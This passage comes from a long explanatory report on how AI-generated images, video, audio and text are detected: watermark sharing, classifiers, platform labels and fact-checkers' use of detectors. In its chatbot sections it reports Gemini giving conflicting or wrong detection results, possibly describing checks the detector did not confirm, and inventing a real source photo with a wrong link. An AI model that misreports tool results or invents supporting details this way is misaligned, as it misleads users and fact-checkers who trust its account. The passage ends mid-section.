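The team, from the University of Naples and Nvidia, trained a classifier to rely on these diagonal patterns, using generated videos from only one model, Pyramid Flow. They did this in two steps:

1. They ran real videos through the part of Pyramid Flow that compresses and enlarges. The results look the same as the originals but carry the generator's traces, so the classifier can't rely on what the videos show.
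2. They replaced parts of the generated videos' signal with the corresponding parts of the real ones, but never the fine diagonal detail. The classifier therefore had to learn from that detail.

A classifier trained without these steps had a balanced accuracy of 71% on four generators it had not seen in training. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of generated videos that a detector flags and the share of real videos that it does not flag, so guessing scores 50%. The first step raised the classifier's balanced accuracy to 88% and the second raised it to 92%.

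The classifier's threshold was in the wrong place for the new generators, which the 71% figure alone does not show. Even without the two steps, the classifier had an AUC of 0.947, so it could usually tell generated videos from real ones. A developer could move the threshold, but would need examples from the new generators to know where to put it.

Corvi and colleagues then compared their classifier with others on 15 generators. This table shows the average published balanced accuracies, with the generators grouped by age.

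| Detector | Generated content used in training | 8 generators from 2022–23 | 7 generators from 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RINE | Images from one model | 86% | 61% |
| DeMamba | Videos from ten models | 96% | 70% |
| Corvi and colleagues | Videos from Pyramid Flow | 95% | 94% |

DeMamba did slightly better than the new classifier on older generators but lost about 25 percentage points on newer ones, even though it was trained on output from ten models. Part of the gap may reflect the age of the training data, since Pyramid Flow is fairly recent. Retraining on Pyramid Flow raised RINE's average over all 15 generators from 74% to 85% but lowered DeMamba's from 84% to 78%, so newer data alone doesn't solve the problem. Corvi and colleagues warn that their method may need retraining when generators use entirely different techniques.

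Classifiers for text seem to transfer less well. Some versions of OpenAI's GPT-2 detector failed on GPT-2's own output when the word-choice settings changed, so there is little reason to expect them to recognise text from the much more fluent models that followed. OpenAI's 2023 classifier was trained on text from 34 language models but still missed most of the AI-written texts in its hardest test.

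### Tests on unfamiliar generators

A classifier's developers usually choose the test as well as the training data. A 2025 competition avoided this by keeping its videos secret. *Advancing Reliable Synthetic Video Detection* (Trapeznikov, Mancino-Ball and colleagues, 2026) describes how 12 teams submitted over 600 versions of their detectors to run on 6,000 video clips, including output from 13 generators. During the competition, the teams saw their scores for only six of the generators, but the final ranking used all 13.

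The detectors did well on unmodified videos, and the organisers describe their success with unfamiliar generators as "surprising". But accuracy fell noticeably in a second task, in which the organisers altered the videos in 14 common ways, such as compressing them, resizing them or filming them with a webcam.

This may explain why detectors did worse on an earlier benchmark, Deepfake-Eval-2024. It collected deepfakes from 88 websites in 52 languages, and existing detectors did much worse on them than on academic test sets, according to Trapeznikov and colleagues. Files from the web have often been compressed and edited several times, so a detector has to cope with both an unfamiliar generator and a damaged signal. The faint traces that generators share may be among the first things this processing removes.

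A more recent benchmark of AI-generated video, *SynthForensics* (2026), found that some detectors did worse than guessing and that even the best lost more than 30 points under heavy compression. A detector retrained on the benchmark's videos reached an AUC of 0.938 on generators that were not in the training data. If its scores for real and generated videos follow bell curves of equal width, it would catch about 44% of generated videos at a false positive rate of 1%. Retraining also made it worse at recognising older deepfakes, which alter real footage instead of generating it. A developer who updates a classifier for new models therefore has to check that it still works on the old ones.

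### Sharing a watermark

A developer's watermark detector can't recognise other developers' watermarks at all. With the wrong key, watermarked text looks the same as unmarked text, and an image detector isn't trained to find another company's pattern. Srinivasan (2024) concluded in *Detecting AI fingerprints* that people could identify all watermarks efficiently only if developers coordinated.

Unless developers coordinate, a person who wants to know whether any AI made a picture has to try each company's tool. This takes time, and the false positives add up. If five detectors each wrongly flag 0.1% of unmarked pictures, independently, about 0.5% of unmarked pictures will be flagged by at least one.

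Companies have dealt with this mainly by adopting Google's watermark, SynthID. Nvidia was the first outside partner and began adding SynthID to videos from its Cosmos models in early 2025, according to Google's *SynthID Detector*. In May 2026, Google's *Making it easier to understand how content was created and edited* named OpenAI, ElevenLabs and the South Korean internet company Kakao as companies adopting it. In June, Apple announced that all images from its new Image Playground app would carry SynthID, according to MacRumors' *Apple Revamps Image Playground With Photorealistic Generation and New Editing Tools* (2026). OpenAI extended the watermark to audio in July.

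The public detector that Google opened in October 2026 covers content from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao, with support for Apple "coming soon" (Simons, 2026, *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*). Users can now check a file for content from all four companies with one upload instead of several. A company that joins also gets a watermark that Google has already tested extensively, and doesn't have to persuade the public to use another detector.

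A company can adopt Google's SynthID watermark without being on Google's list. ElevenLabs has added SynthID to its audio since June 2026, but *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026) doesn't include it among the four companies that the detector's site names. Someone with a suspicious voice recording would be wise to also try ElevenLabs' own detector.

A shared watermark can also make the result less specific. According to Rijo, a positive result on the site means that the file probably came from an AI model that uses SynthID, but it doesn't identify whose model. That is enough for a fact-checker who only needs to know that a picture is fake. An investigator who wants to ask a company about one of its users needs to know which company, and may have to use that company's own detector as well. OpenAI's detector, for example, looks specifically for SynthID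 watermarks that came from OpenAI.

Sharing a watermark also creates a common weakness. If someone finds an easy way to remove SynthID from Google's pictures, the same method may well work on pictures from OpenAI, Kakao and Apple. If each company used its own watermark, an attacker might have to develop a method for each.

### What the shared watermark leaves out

Google tells users of its detection site, "This is not a general AI detector." Meta and ByteDance, two of the largest companies that do not use SynthID, have their own watermarks and detectors. Google's site will not identify content from Meta's Muse Image or ByteDance's CapCut as AI-generated unless someone has also edited it with a tool that adds SynthID.

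The scheme doesn't cover text either, because Anthropic and OpenAI each watermark text with their own key. A teacher who suspects that a student used AI would need access to each company's detector and would have to check the work with each one.

Content Credentials offer another way to recognise files from many companies. The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google's SynthID* reports that the coalition behind the standard had more than 6,000 members and affiliates by early 2026. But credentials are easily lost, so they mostly help with files that have not been shared much.

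A detector can also miss older content from its developer's own models. The EBU points out that OpenAI's detector can't find a watermark in anything OpenAI's models made before the company began watermarking. A ChatGPT picture from 2025 may still have its Content Credentials, but a screenshot of it has neither the credentials nor a watermark. ElevenLabs has had the reverse problem, since its old classifier doesn't work reliably on audio from its newer v3 model.

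### A survey of 50 image generators

The largest gap comes from services that don't mark their output. Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025), in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, examined 50 popular image generators, most of them from the top results in Google Search and Apple's App Store and the rest from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. They made at least two pictures with each generator, usually one of a PhD student and one of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. They then searched the files, the documentation and any public code for machine-readable marks.

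Such marks appeared in 19 of the 50 systems (38%). Companies that had built their own image model were much more likely to use them than those that had not.

| Type of system | Systems tested | Systems with a machine-readable mark |
|---|---|---|
| The company uses its own model | 10 | 8 |
| The company says that it uses another developer's model | 15 | 6 |
| Open models and apps on Hugging Face | 10 | 2 |
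| The company doesn't say whose model it uses | 15 | 3 |

The 38% overstates what a detector could find. Five of the 19 systems marked only some of their pictures. Only eight used an invisible watermark, and the other 11 relied on information attached to the file, which a screenshot removes.

However, the survey may have missed some watermarks, because the team could use detectors for only two invisible ones, one from Google and one from an open-source library. The count also gives a little-known app the same weight as ChatGPT. The biggest companies were the most likely to mark their pictures, so the share of all AI pictures with a mark was probably well above 38%. Google says it had watermarked more than 100 billion images and videos by May 2026.

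The figures date from early 2025, and the share of systems with marks has probably risen since then, because OpenAI has added a watermark, SynthID, to its images and the EU's AI Act has required marking since August 2026. Rijsbosch and colleagues also found that developers often marked images made in their own apps but not those that other services made with the same models. OpenAI's change addresses this weakness by also adding SynthID to images that other companies generate through its programming interface, so marking them no longer depends on each app's developer.

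This solution isn't available for open-weight models, which run on other people's computers. Many of the 50 systems used open models from Stability AI and Black Forest Labs, which provide a watermarking library with some of these models. But the library is separate from the model, so anyone who runs the model can leave it out. Rijsbosch and colleagues found no trace of the watermark in many of the systems that used these companies' models.

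One proposal is to build a watermark into the way the model generates pictures, so that every picture has one unless someone deliberately removes it. This would catch careless users and small app developers who never thought to add one. A determined misuser could still try to remove the watermark, or use an older model that never had one.

OpenAI could stop people from making new DALL·E 3 images by retiring the model, but nobody can withdraw such older open-weight models from the computers that already have them. Two of the five most downloaded Hugging Face models that Rijsbosch and colleagues tested were Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, from 2022, and neither marked its images. If misusers choose such models, agreements among the large companies will not help to detect the images they make.

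### Nvidia's general detector

In April 2026, Nvidia released a classifier, the Synthetic Video Detector, to try to cover this gap for video. It builds on Corvi and colleagues' method and on the winning entry in the 2025 competition. According to Nvidia's *synthetic-video-detector* (2026), it was trained on real videos and the output of four generators, one of them Nvidia's own. To recognise video from any other generator, it relies on traces that models share.

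The detector crops each frame to 504 by 504 pixels and passes it through two image-recognition models, which look for these traces. Each frame gets a score between 0 (real) and 1 (generated), and the video's score is the average over all frames, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's new Synthetic Video Detector can identify fake AI videos*.

The published accuracy has risen quickly. The first version scored 86% on Nvidia's own set of 4,000 videos. In July, Nvidia reported that the detector correctly classified up to 92% of uncompressed videos, 87% with light compression (15%) and 82% with heavier compression (50%). By September, Nvidia (2026) reported 99.3% accuracy for videos generated from a text description and 97.7% for those generated from a picture.

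These numbers are little help in judging how far to trust a positive result. Biometric Update's *Nvidia brings synthetic video detection to enterprise AI platform* notes that Nvidia published no false positive rate with the July figures, and no results for individual generators. The September figures are even harder to interpret. They may count only generated videos, since real footage isn't made from a text description or a picture. A detector that labelled every video as generated would score 100% on such a test.

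The table compares this kind of detector with a watermark detector on 1,000 videos. Of these, 100 are generated, and 40 of the generated videos carry a shared watermark. The table assumes that the watermark detector finds 99% of marked videos and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others, which is close to Google's results for images. It also assumes that Nvidia's detector achieves its published accuracy on both real and generated videos.

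| Detector | Generated videos flagged | Real videos flagged | Precision | Generated videos missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark detector | 40 | 1 | 98% | 60 |
| Nvidia, July, uncompressed (92%) | 92 | 72 | 56% | 8 |
| Nvidia, July, 50% compression (82%) | 82 | 162 | 34% | 18 |
| Nvidia, September, text-to-video (99.3%) | 99 | 6 | 94% | 1 |

In the July figures, the general detector finds more than twice as many generated videos as the watermark detector, but about half or more of its flags are wrong. If the September figure also holds for real footage and for files that people have compressed and shared, the general detector would be nearly as trustworthy as the watermark detector and would miss almost no generated videos. The EBU had mixed results when it tried the public demo over the summer, before Nvidia announced the improvement.

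Assuming equal error rates probably overstates the precision of Nvidia's detector. Nvidia says it deliberately set the detector to wrongly flag real videos more readily than it misses generated ones. An accuracy of 92% on an equal mix of real and generated videos could mean, for example, that it catches 98% of generated videos but wrongly flags 14% of real ones. On the 1,000 videos in the table, it would then flag 98 generated videos and 126 real ones, for a precision of 44%.

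That setting makes sense if a flag only leads an editor to look more closely. Nvidia presents the tool this way, suggesting that newsrooms use the score to decide which clips to review first, hold back or send for deeper analysis. A newsroom could also check for a watermark first. Finding one would usually settle whether an AI tool had made or edited the clip, and the newsroom could then run the general detector on the clips with no watermark.

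In May 2026 Google announced a detection service for its cloud customers that covers content from Google's models and from "other popular models", starting with a small group of partners. Like Nvidia, Google gives organisations the widest coverage, while its free public detector still recognises only SynthID.

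## What happens when a detector gives a wrong or misread answer?

Full Fact investigated five politicians' images that Google's detector had flagged, although the people who posted them denied using AI. Google updated the detector afterwards, in October 2026, which suggests that the company found something to correct.

Chance alone probably doesn't explain five such cases. In Google's own tests, SynthID's detector wrongly flagged about 0.1% of unmarked pictures, or about five in 5,000. Unless Full Fact checked thousands of pictures, either the detector makes more mistakes on ordinary political photos than in Google's tests, or some of the pictures did contain AI edits. Full Fact called the images only "apparently real", and a politician might not know that an assistant had tidied up a photo with an AI tool, or might have a reason to deny it.

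A person whose real photo gets flagged has no good way to appeal. They can show the original file from the camera, but they can't prove that the published version lacks the watermark, because only Google and its partners have tools that read it.

### A chatbot between the user and the detector

In January 2026 the White House posted a picture on X of the activist Nekima Levy Armstrong in tears during her arrest. Less than an hour earlier, Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem had posted a picture of the same scene in which Levy Armstrong looked composed. According to The Intercept's *Google's AI Detection Tool Can't Decide* (2026), its reporters uploaded both pictures and a cropped copy of the White House version to Google's chatbot, Gemini, and asked for a SynthID check. Gemini's answer was that Google's AI had probably generated or altered the White House picture and the cropped copy,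 and that Noem's version seemed to be the original. The Intercept published this result.

A few hours later, Google told the reporters that it couldn't reproduce the result, so they asked Gemini again. This time the answer didn't mention SynthID. It called the White House picture "an authentic photograph" and described Levy Armstrong as looking stoic, which fits only Noem's version. Less than an hour later, Gemini's answer was that a SynthID check had found no sign of Google's AI. Google never explained why the answers conflicted.

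The picture was certainly doctored. The White House called it a meme, and Levy Armstrong's lawyer, who was at the arrest, said she had not been crying. But it is still unclear whether anyone used Google's AI to alter it. The detector may have first found a watermark that wasn't there, or later missed a real one. Gemini may also have given its first answer without a positive result from the detector.

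That could happen because Gemini is a language model that passes on results from a separate detection program. When someone asks it about a picture, roughly four things have to go right:

1. Gemini treats the question as a request for a check and calls the detector.
2. The software gives the detector the correct file.
3. The detector tests for the watermark and returns a result.
4. Gemini writes an answer that matches the result.

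Google's published error rates for SynthID cover only the detector's test. They don't measure how often Gemini skips the check, mixes up files or reports something the detector didn't find.

Schenk's *Warning* describes a mix-up of files that Lead Stories documented in July 2026. The fact-checkers made a picture and a video with Gemini, and photographed and filmed a person themselves. In each of four chats, they uploaded one real and one generated file and asked about each in turn. Gemini repeated its result for the first file when asked about the second, so all four second answers were wrong. It cleared two generated files and flagged two real ones. Each time, a graphic showed that Gemini was contacting the detection tool, so users had no reason to suspect a problem.

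This bug might have affected careful users most. If they first tested the detector on a picture they knew had a watermark, it would then have flagged every later file too. Google told Lead Stories on 16 July that it had fixed the problem worldwide, and the fact-checkers' own tests seemed to confirm this.

Gemini can also add false details to a correct result. *Google Launches New Website to Detect AI Fakes* (Novak, 2026) describes a test with a generated picture of Donald Trump and the Texas politician Ken Paxton on a golf course with Grimace, a McDonald's mascot. Gemini correctly identified the picture as generated or edited, but added that someone had inserted Grimace into a real photo of the two men, taken in Florida in March 2024. Novak could not find that photo. When asked for it, Gemini gave a link to a picture of the men shaking hands. A user who trusted the whole answer would have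 believed that the golf outing was real.

A standalone detector, such as OpenAI's or Google's public site, avoids most of these problems because it can show a fixed message for each result. But Gemini is still a natural place to ask, and its SynthID check recognises only content from Google's own tools, according to Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*. It may therefore miss a ChatGPT picture that Google's site would flag.

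### Chatbots that judge by appearance

Chatbots often answer questions about fakes without using a detector. In November 2025, the news agency AFP reported on a fabricated picture that appeared to show Elizaldy Co, a former Philippine lawmaker facing corruption charges, in Portugal. When people looking for Co asked Google's AI search mode about the picture, it answered that the picture was authentic. AFP traced the picture, which had more than a million views, to a web developer who had made it "for fun" with Google's image generator, according to The Star's *AI's blind spot*. AFP also found that Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot had both identified a Gemini-made picture of a protest in Pakistan-administered Kashmir as real.

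Both pictures probably contained a SynthID watermark, because Google had been adding it to its generated images since 2023. But according to Novak, Google only built a check for the watermark into Gemini at the end of 2025. The chatbots were most likely judging the pictures by how they looked, which is difficult when image generators are designed to make realistic pictures.

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested the same weakness with video. Its analysts made 20 videos of false claims with OpenAI's Sora and asked three chatbots about them, as The Decoder reports. Sora normally put a small moving logo on its videos, so NewsGuard tested versions with and without it.

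| Chatbot | Missed without the logo | Missed with the logo |
|---|---|---|
| Grok | 95% | 30% |
| ChatGPT | 92.5% | 7.5% |
| Gemini | 78% | 0% |

All three chatbots missed most of the videos without a logo and sometimes confirmed the invented events as real, according to OECD's *AI Chatbots Fail to Detect AI-Generated Videos, Enabling Misinformation Spread* (2026). Twenty videos are too few to rank the chatbots. OpenAI may still have been able to recognise its own videos, because it had internal searches for tracing videos to Sora, but nothing suggests that ChatGPT could use them. OpenAI's public detector didn't accept videos when the EBU reviewed it in summer 2026.

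Published fact-checks don't reliably correct chatbots' wrong answers. Full Fact (2026) asked several chatbots about fakes and false claims circulating online, and got misinformation both before and after it published articles about those fakes and claims. Someone who asks a chatbot "Is this real?" may get a detector's result, a guess based on appearance or a summary of web pages, all in the same confident tone.

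### Real photographs that carry a watermark

People can also misread a correct result. According to Google's help page, a SynthID watermark means that Google's AI created or edited "all or part" of a picture, so a watermarked picture can still show a real event. If a photographer uses Google's AI to replace the grey sky in a photo of a real demonstration, the detector may correctly flag the photo, and opponents can then use the result to claim that the demonstration never happened.

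A small edit to a picture can be more misleading than a large one. Adding tears to a face can change the meaning of a news photo, while replacing the sky may not. Google warns that minor edits may not leave a detectable watermark, so a detector could flag the new sky and miss the tears. For videos, Gemini identifies which parts contain the watermark, so a journalist at least knows where to look.

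Experiments suggest that even accurate AI labels can make people doubt true information. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a user study of AI labels as a defense against misinformation, participants were less likely to believe true claims when the accompanying picture had an AI label. The researchers suspect that people who dislike AI transfer their distrust from the picture to the claim, but say this effect may change as people get used to legitimate AI images.

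The effect of a label also seems to depend on what else people expect to see. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, who showed people identical Airbnb profiles, all written by humans, and attributed some to AI. The attribution reduced trust only when participants thought they were seeing a mixture of human and AI profiles. Most people now see such a mixture online every day, so a flag on a lightly edited photo could damage its credibility. However, these studies nearly always measure what people report afterwards, and a label might change what people are willing to say more than what they believe.

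Researchers have also shown that outsiders can add some watermarks to content the model didn't make, so someone could watermark a genuine photo to discredit it.

### Reading "not detected" as "real"

The opposite mistake is to treat a missing watermark as proof that a picture is genuine. Novak uploaded a picture made with Grok, which doesn't use SynthID, to Google's new site. The site found no watermark and reported that the picture was "unlikely" to come from a SynthID partner. It added that the picture might have been made by another company's AI, or by a partner's AI before that partner adopted the watermark. The message is accurate, but Novak expects plenty of people to notice only that the check found nothing and conclude that the picture is real.

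Google's help page for Gemini is less carefully worded. It says that if Gemini finds no watermark, Google's AI didn't create or edit the file, but it later says that a watermark may become undetectable after many alterations.

How much a negative result should reassure someone depends largely on what share of fakes come from models the detector covers. Suppose people check 1,000 suspicious pictures, half of them fake, and the detector recognises 95% of the fakes from covered models. These numbers are invented, and the table ignores false alarms because they would hardly change it.

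| Share of fakes from covered models | Fakes flagged | Fakes not flagged | Share of unflagged pictures that are fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 95 | 405 | 45% |
| 40% | 190 | 310 | 38% |
| 80% | 380 | 120 | 19% |

Before the check, each of these pictures had a 50% chance of being fake. At 20% coverage, a negative result lowers that chance only to 45%. Even at 80% coverage, nearly one in five of the pictures that pass is fake.

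iMagazine's *Detektor SynthID od Google to pułapka. Da złośliwym aktorom najlepszy certyfikat autentyczności* (2026), a column in a Polish technology magazine, argues that Google has given liars a certificate of authenticity. A swindler can use an open-weight model with no watermark, then tell victims that the official detector found nothing. The column compares Google's tool to a smoke detector that responds only to scented candles from its maker's own shop. It gives no example of anyone using the trick, but the trick would cost nothing and wouldn't require removing a watermark.

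People make a similar inference from warning labels. When only some items in a set carry a warning, people find the unlabeled ones more credible, which psychologists call the implied truth effect. According to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, the effect persists even after researchers explain the labeling policy to participants. If the same is true of detectors, small print about other companies' models won't prevent the misunderstanding.

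The evidence on AI labels in particular is mixed. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* also found that labels on some pictures affected how people judged unlabeled content, and offers the implied truth effect as one explanation. Another is that people watching for AI fakes pay less attention to ordinary misinformation, such as a real photo with a false caption. Altay and Gilardi found no such spillover when they tested AI labels on headlines, perhaps because people respond differently to text and pictures.

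None of these experiments tested people who had uploaded a file to a detector themselves. Those people could react less strongly, because they see an explanation next to the result, or more strongly, because they know a tool has examined this particular file. A developer could test this fairly cheaply by showing users different versions of the "not detected" message and asking how likely the picture is to be real.

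Wider use of watermarks won't necessarily solve the problem. As more models add them, a negative result becomes better evidence that content isn't AI-generated, and people have more reason to rely on it. They would then be more likely to believe the remaining fakes from unmarked models that pass the check.

### Text classifiers and non-native writers

The best-known harm from false alarms comes from classifiers trained to detect AI-written text. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford ran seven detectors, one of them OpenAI's, on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for the TOEFL, an English test. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the essays as AI-written, and 89 of the 91 were flagged by at least one detector. The same detectors were almost always right about essays by American eighth-graders.

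Many of these detectors relied on how predictable a text's words were, and people with a limited vocabulary tend to use predictable words. When the team asked ChatGPT to enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the average false positive rate fell to about 12%, so using AI made the essays less likely to be flagged as AI-written.

Later work suggests that developers can avoid this bias. Jiang, Hao and colleagues (2024), at the company that runs the GRE graduate admissions test, built detectors from a large sample of GRE essays. The detectors were almost perfectly accurate and showed no evidence of bias against non-native speakers. But they only had to recognise ChatGPT's answers to one kind of exam question, with plenty of human essays of the same kind for comparison. A public detector has to handle every type of text, often from writers unlike those in its training data.

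Text watermarks should largely avoid this bias, since the watermark's key doesn't depend on a writer's vocabulary. But they can mark text that an AI has only translated or polished, and non-native speakers may ask for this help more often than others. If a university treats every flag as proof of cheating, non-native speakers could still face more unfair accusations than their classmates, even if the detector produces no false positives.

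### Do correct detections outweigh these errors?

For image watermarks, correct results probably far outnumber false alarms. In the table's middle row, the detector identifies 190 fakes. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, it would wrongly flag at most about one of the 500 real pictures. Full Fact's five cases are a reason to doubt that the rate is always that low, but even a rate of 1% would mean only five real pictures wrongly flagged.

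False reassurance is a much larger risk. In the same row, 310 fakes pass the check. If one user in ten took "not detected" to mean "real", 31 fakes would gain credibility. Assuming that wrongly trusting one fake does as much harm as exposing another does good, the harm would equal the benefit if about 61% of users made this mistake (190/310), or only 23% at 20% coverage. This calculation overstates the harm somewhat, because some of those users would have believed the fake without checking it.

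A correct detection is most useful when other evidence is slow or hard to get. The Intercept notes that, besides the McConnell picture, SynthID helped debunk a fake picture of Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro under arrest. But for the White House picture, Noem's earlier post was better evidence than anything from Gemini, and the contradictory answers only distracted from it.

The balance of benefit and harm is worse for text classifiers in schools. A newsroom that wrongly suspects a photo can look for other evidence before publishing, but a student may have no way to prove that they wrote an essay. A tool that flags 61% of honest essays from one group of students does them serious harm, even if it also catches many cheats.

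## Do platforms, fact-checkers and the public use these detectors?

People run more than a million checks a day with Google's detection tools, but Google and its partners watermark several hundred million new items a day. The table shows the totals Google has announced for SynthID.

| Date | Items watermarked so far | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Over 10 billion | No figure |
| November 2025 | Over 20 billion | No figure |
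| May 2026 | Over 100 billion, plus 60,000 years of audio | 50 million in the Gemini app |
| October 2026 | Over 180 billion | Over 1 million a day |

The November total comes from Kohli and Richardson's *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* (2025), and the October total from gen-ai.news' *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks* (2026). The daily number of checks across Search, Chrome and the Gemini app comes from Kitson's *Google's AI content detector now available to the public* (2026).

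Checking has grown faster than watermarking. Between November 2025 and May 2026, people made about 280,000 checks a day in the Gemini app, while the number of watermarked items grew by about 440 million a day, or one check for every 1,600 new items. By October, there was roughly one check for every 570 new items.

Even at the October rate, people would check at most about 0.2% of new watermarked items. The share must be lower, since people also check files without a watermark and many check the same viral picture. Most of the other items probably don't need checking, because their makers never publish them or don't present them as real. The figures don't show what share of harmful items people check, or how often a check finds a watermark.

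### Labels on social media

Social media platforms could automatically check far more items than people can check by hand. On 23 October 2025, Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, published its first audit of how well platforms label AI content. Over three weeks, it put 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms labeled only 169 of them (33%).

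Pinterest had the highest labeling rate, at 55%. TikTok labeled only the AI videos made with its own in-app tool, and Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators. Meta, Pinterest and TikTok didn't dispute the results and told Indicator that their labeling would improve.

Every platform except Instagram had improved by the second audit, on 18 March 2026. This time Indicator posted more than 200 images and videos made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. The table combines its results with details from IPTC, a standards body for the news industry.

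| Platform | Share labeled | OpenAI content | Google content | Meta content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | All | All | None |
| Pinterest | 67% | All | None | Labeled |
| YouTube | About 50% | All | Not reported | Apparently none |
| TikTok | About a third | Not reported | Not reported | Apparently none |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105) | Apparently none | Apparently none | Some |

Many of these failures came from incompatible metadata formats. Meta's generator added a simple tag to the file's metadata, in a format that IPTC maintains. OpenAI and Google put the same information inside Content Credentials, but used different versions of the standard. LinkedIn read the credentials but not the tag. Pinterest read the tag and OpenAI's credentials, but not Google's more complex ones.

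LinkedIn and Pinterest therefore each missed content from one of the three generators, which would explain why both scored 67%. A platform that read all the information that either one reads would have labeled content from all three. IPTC recommends that generators add both kinds of information.

None of this required a watermark detector, and the results suggest that some platforms weren't using one. Google had been adding its SynthID watermark to its images since 2023, so scanning for it should have caught most of the Google content that Pinterest missed. Instagram seems to have relied on the tag alone.

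YouTube's result is more surprising, because Google owns both YouTube and the SynthID detector. If the posts were split evenly among the three generators, OpenAI's content would account for about 33 of YouTube's 50 percentage points, leaving 17. YouTube would then have labeled only about half of the content from Google's own tools.

Platforms may also detect AI content without telling users. Andy Parsons, who works on Content Credentials at Adobe, told Indicator that many platforms read the credentials but sometimes use them only internally. The audits measured visible labels, so they would miss any internal use, such as ranking posts or investigating accounts.

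Platforms have since expanded their scanning. *Seven platforms, one rule*, published by Compare the Cloud, reports that since 1 June 2026 Meta has scanned every ad on Facebook and Instagram for AI-generated images and video, including those made with other companies' tools. Advertisers can't opt out. TikTok's detection systems have labeled more than three billion videos, but that total doesn't show how many AI videos TikTok missed.

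It isn't clear whether either company's systems look for SynthID. Google suggests that businesses use its cloud detection service to sort feeds or label posts, but it didn't name the first partners. There seems to be no public evidence that any of the five platforms scans all ordinary uploads for another company's watermark.

This matters most for content that has already spread, because a platform that reads only attached information can't label a screenshot. So a viral fake is probably less likely to be labeled than the new files in Indicator's audits. Some platforms may not label AI content at all. According to Compare the Cloud, Reddit, where the McConnell picture spread, has no site-wide policy on AI content and leaves it to each community's moderators.

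Experts disagree about how much of the problem is technical. Hany Farid, a UC Berkeley professor and co-founder of a deepfake detection company, told Indicator that labeling "is not the highest priority for platforms". Brendan Quinn, IPTC's managing director, thinks platforms could read Content Credentials right away if they wanted to. The March results support Quinn's view, because Pinterest and LinkedIn each already read what the other missed.

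Scanning every upload for watermarks is harder because a platform needs access to each company's detector, and even a low error rate produces many mistakes. If people upload 100 million unmarked pictures a day and the detector wrongly flags 0.1% of them, the platform would mislabel 100,000 a day.

### Fact-checkers and investigators

Fact-checkers now use these detectors routinely, usually alongside other evidence. The Next Web calls the McConnell picture of July 2026 SynthID's first high-profile success. McConnell had rarely appeared in public since going to hospital after an emergency call on 14 June, so the picture was more believable and harder to disprove.

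According to Payne, Lead Stories also found that the tubes in the image blended into each other, the skin looked waxy and the monitors were distorted. Its searches of Google News and Yahoo News turned up no reports that McConnell was on life support. These findings were inconclusive and much weaker evidence than the watermark, since a real photo can look odd and a hospital stay can remain private.

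The timing was also lucky, because OpenAI had added SynthID to its images only seven weeks before the post. If someone had made the picture in April, it would have had only Content Credentials, which the screenshots would have removed.

Full Fact used SynthID to check a picture of a huge crowd that people said showed the Unite the Kingdom march on 16 May 2026. According to Full Fact's *Image of crowd doesn't show last weekend's Unite the Kingdom march* (2026), the picture had been online since at least February. This ruled out both that claim and a second one, that the picture showed a Shakira concert in Brazil on 2 May. The watermark showed that someone had made or edited the picture with Google's AI, but Full Fact didn't need it to disprove the claims.

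The watermark was more important in Full Fact's *Fake pictures of Katie Hopkins in hospital shared online*. Three pictures, all with a SynthID watermark, appeared to show Hopkins, a British media personality, in a hospital gown, and many commenters seemed to believe them. Full Fact found that the scar or dressing was in a different place in each picture, and that neither her accounts nor any news outlet had published them.

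PolitiFact also recommends the detectors to its readers. Its March 2026 guide to fake images of the war with Iran suggests comparing street signs with online maps and looking for footage from other angles, then mentions tools such as Gemini's watermark check. In a July article on a McConnell photo, PolitiFact listed watermark checks first.

Watermarks seem to be more useful to fact-checkers than Content Credentials. A techyes reporter's article (2026) suggests anecdotally that fact-checkers and media agencies have used SynthID watermarks more reliably. This makes sense because viral pictures have usually lost their credentials.

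Published fact-checks probably make detectors look more useful than they are. Finding a watermark makes a good headline, but fact-checkers who don't find one may not mention that they looked. Nobody seems to have counted how many of the fakes that fact-checkers examine have a watermark.

Detectors can also help investigators work out which tools a propaganda campaign uses. The security company Recorded Future (2024) described Operation Undercut, a Russian influence campaign that tried to discredit EU leaders and increase tensions between member states and Brussels. Its videos very likely used voiceovers from several commercial AI tools, including ElevenLabs.

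Recorded Future's researchers ran the clips through ElevenLabs' public classifier and got a match, according to dev.ua, a Ukrainian technology site. Some portrayed Ukrainian politicians as corrupt, and one portrayed sending American Abrams tanks to Ukraine as pointless.

PolitiFact got a 2% result from the same classifier for the New Hampshire robocall, a recording that had come through the phone system. The propaganda clips were online videos, which probably preserved more of the traces the classifier detects.

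### How the public got access

Google took more than a year to open its detection site to everyone. In May 2025 it gave early testers access and invited journalists, media professionals and researchers to join a waitlist. Six months later it let anyone check images in the Gemini app, and in December it added video. In May 2026 it added image checks to Search and announced that they would come to Chrome, where a user can circle a picture on a web page and ask whether AI made it.

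At that point, Google had scrapped its plan to open a separate site, Google DeepMind's Pushmeet Kohli told The Verge (Weatherbed, 2026, *Google is trying to make deepfake detection more accessible for everyone*). Weatherbed pointed out that people who want to avoid generative AI might dislike having to use Gemini to identify it.

On 2 August, laws in California and the EU began requiring companies that make generative AI tools to offer public detectors, as Indicator explains. Google opened its detector site to everyone on 7 October. Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* presents this as the next step after testing it with journalists and collecting their feedback.

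Many other companies were slower. On 12 August, Indicator reported on a study it had conducted with the human rights organisation WITNESS. It found detectors for only six of the 13 companies it examined, and it fooled all but one of those detectors.

The table shows who could use the main detectors in late 2026.

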